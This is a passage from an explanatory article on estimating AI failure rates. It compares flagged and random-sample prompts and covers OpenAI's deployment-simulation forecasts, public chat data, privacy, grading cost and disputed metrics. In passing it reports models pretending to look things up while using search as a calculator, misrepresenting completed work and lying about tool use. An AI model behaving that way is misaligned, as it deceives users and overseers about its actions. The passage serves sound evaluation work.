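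| | Fails easy prompts | Fails hard prompts | Failure rate in use | Failure rate on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 40% | 3.0% | 27% |
| New model A | 0.5% | 20% | 1.5% | 14% |
| New model B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 8% |

The flagged prompts are a fair guide to model A, which fails half as often as the old model both in use and in the test. They are misleading for model B, which is better than the old model on hard prompts but worse on easy ones. Model B therefore does by far the best in the test but fails most often in use, so a user who called it a step backwards would be right.

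Prompts that users flagged as failures can show whether a new model has fixed the problems users noticed in old ones, but they can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar prompts went well or how many failures users missed or didn't bother to flag. They also put the model that produced the flagged errors at a disadvantage when models are compared. If that model is erratic, some of its failures were bad luck, and another model that is no better will avoid many of them.

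### Tests on a random sample of conversations

A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem. For the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charted factual errors in real ChatGPT use.

| | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
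| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These models are old now, but the chart shows roughly what Mara would want to know about a current one. It also shows that the ranking depends on the unit, since o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by claims and slightly worse when measured by responses. The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards report only the tests on flagged conversations.

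*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has since developed the method further, mainly to predict misbehaviour. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model writes the next response, and another model grades it by fixed instructions. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates of misbehaviour in the simulated and real responses. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

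This allowed them to compare random prompts with prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The random prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases. The flagged prompts predicted it correctly in 7, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and none involved ordinary factual mistakes, but the result is a reason to be careful with flagged prompts even for comparing models.

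The method was less impressive at forecasting actual rates. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next, but on average they didn't. The largest error was for using web search as a calculator while pretending to look something up. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is a strong reason to rerun Mara's questions in her own app.

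The GPT-5.6 card has forecasts of this kind for Sol. It predicts, for example, that about 8.6 responses in 100,000 would break OpenAI's rule on harassment, and that Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent what work it had completed. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

None of this would settle Mara's dispute. The ChatGPT studies used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, the developer interface and every conversation with an attached file. If Mara's firm has a business account, her questions about scanned invoices would be excluded because of both the account type and the attached files.

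### Privacy

People outside the companies can't see such conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public collection could be used instead. They used WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They had new models answer about 100,000 of its prompts and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. On average, the two rates differed by a factor of about three.

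That is surprisingly good for rare events and old prompts, but not good enough for Sam, whose estimated rate of 13.4% is only 2.7 times the benchmark's. The errors were also about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use. Public chats from 2023 contain little agentic work.

Mara's own audit has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because her questions contain her clients' financial details. She can have the audit done inside her firm and share only the counts, or replace names and amounts before the expert sees the questions, as long as the changes don't make them easier. She may still have to withhold some questions, and the report should then give the failure rate as a range. If she withholds 20 of 200 questions and the model fails 18 of the other 180, the failure rate on all 200 is between 9% (18/200) and 19% (38/200). Whether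 that rate is above a 10% threshold depends on the 20 withheld questions.

### Cost

Grading takes most of the time. If the expert needs ten minutes per answer and Mara needs five, grading 200 answers takes them a combined 50 hours. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many answers. An audit on this scale makes sense for a firm choosing a service for 100 accountants. Tom could ask a well-travelled friend to check 30 of his plans, which would be enough to reveal a 20% failure rate but not a 2% one.

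To reduce the cost, Zhao suggests that experts grade part of the sample while a model or a set of rules grades all of it. The investigator then uses the overlap to estimate the automated grader's errors. Skipping the experts would be risky. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for avoiding hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. The company traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Two model graders that agree may also be making the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

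### Who does the measuring

A provider wants the measured failure rate to be low, while a user who has already complained may want it to be high. Sheahan and Carroll faced this problem when they had an OpenAI model judge responses from 15 models by four companies, including their own. They acknowledge that the judge might have been "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. In Mara's audit, each side could name one grader, and someone with no stake in the result could draw the sample and keep the list of who wrote each answer.

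Even an honest provider can leave outsiders unable to judge a figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies on 3 September, 2% later that day, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

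OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at another company, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. For a rate of 4.2%, the 95% confidence interval would be 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of a difference between two models might be chance.
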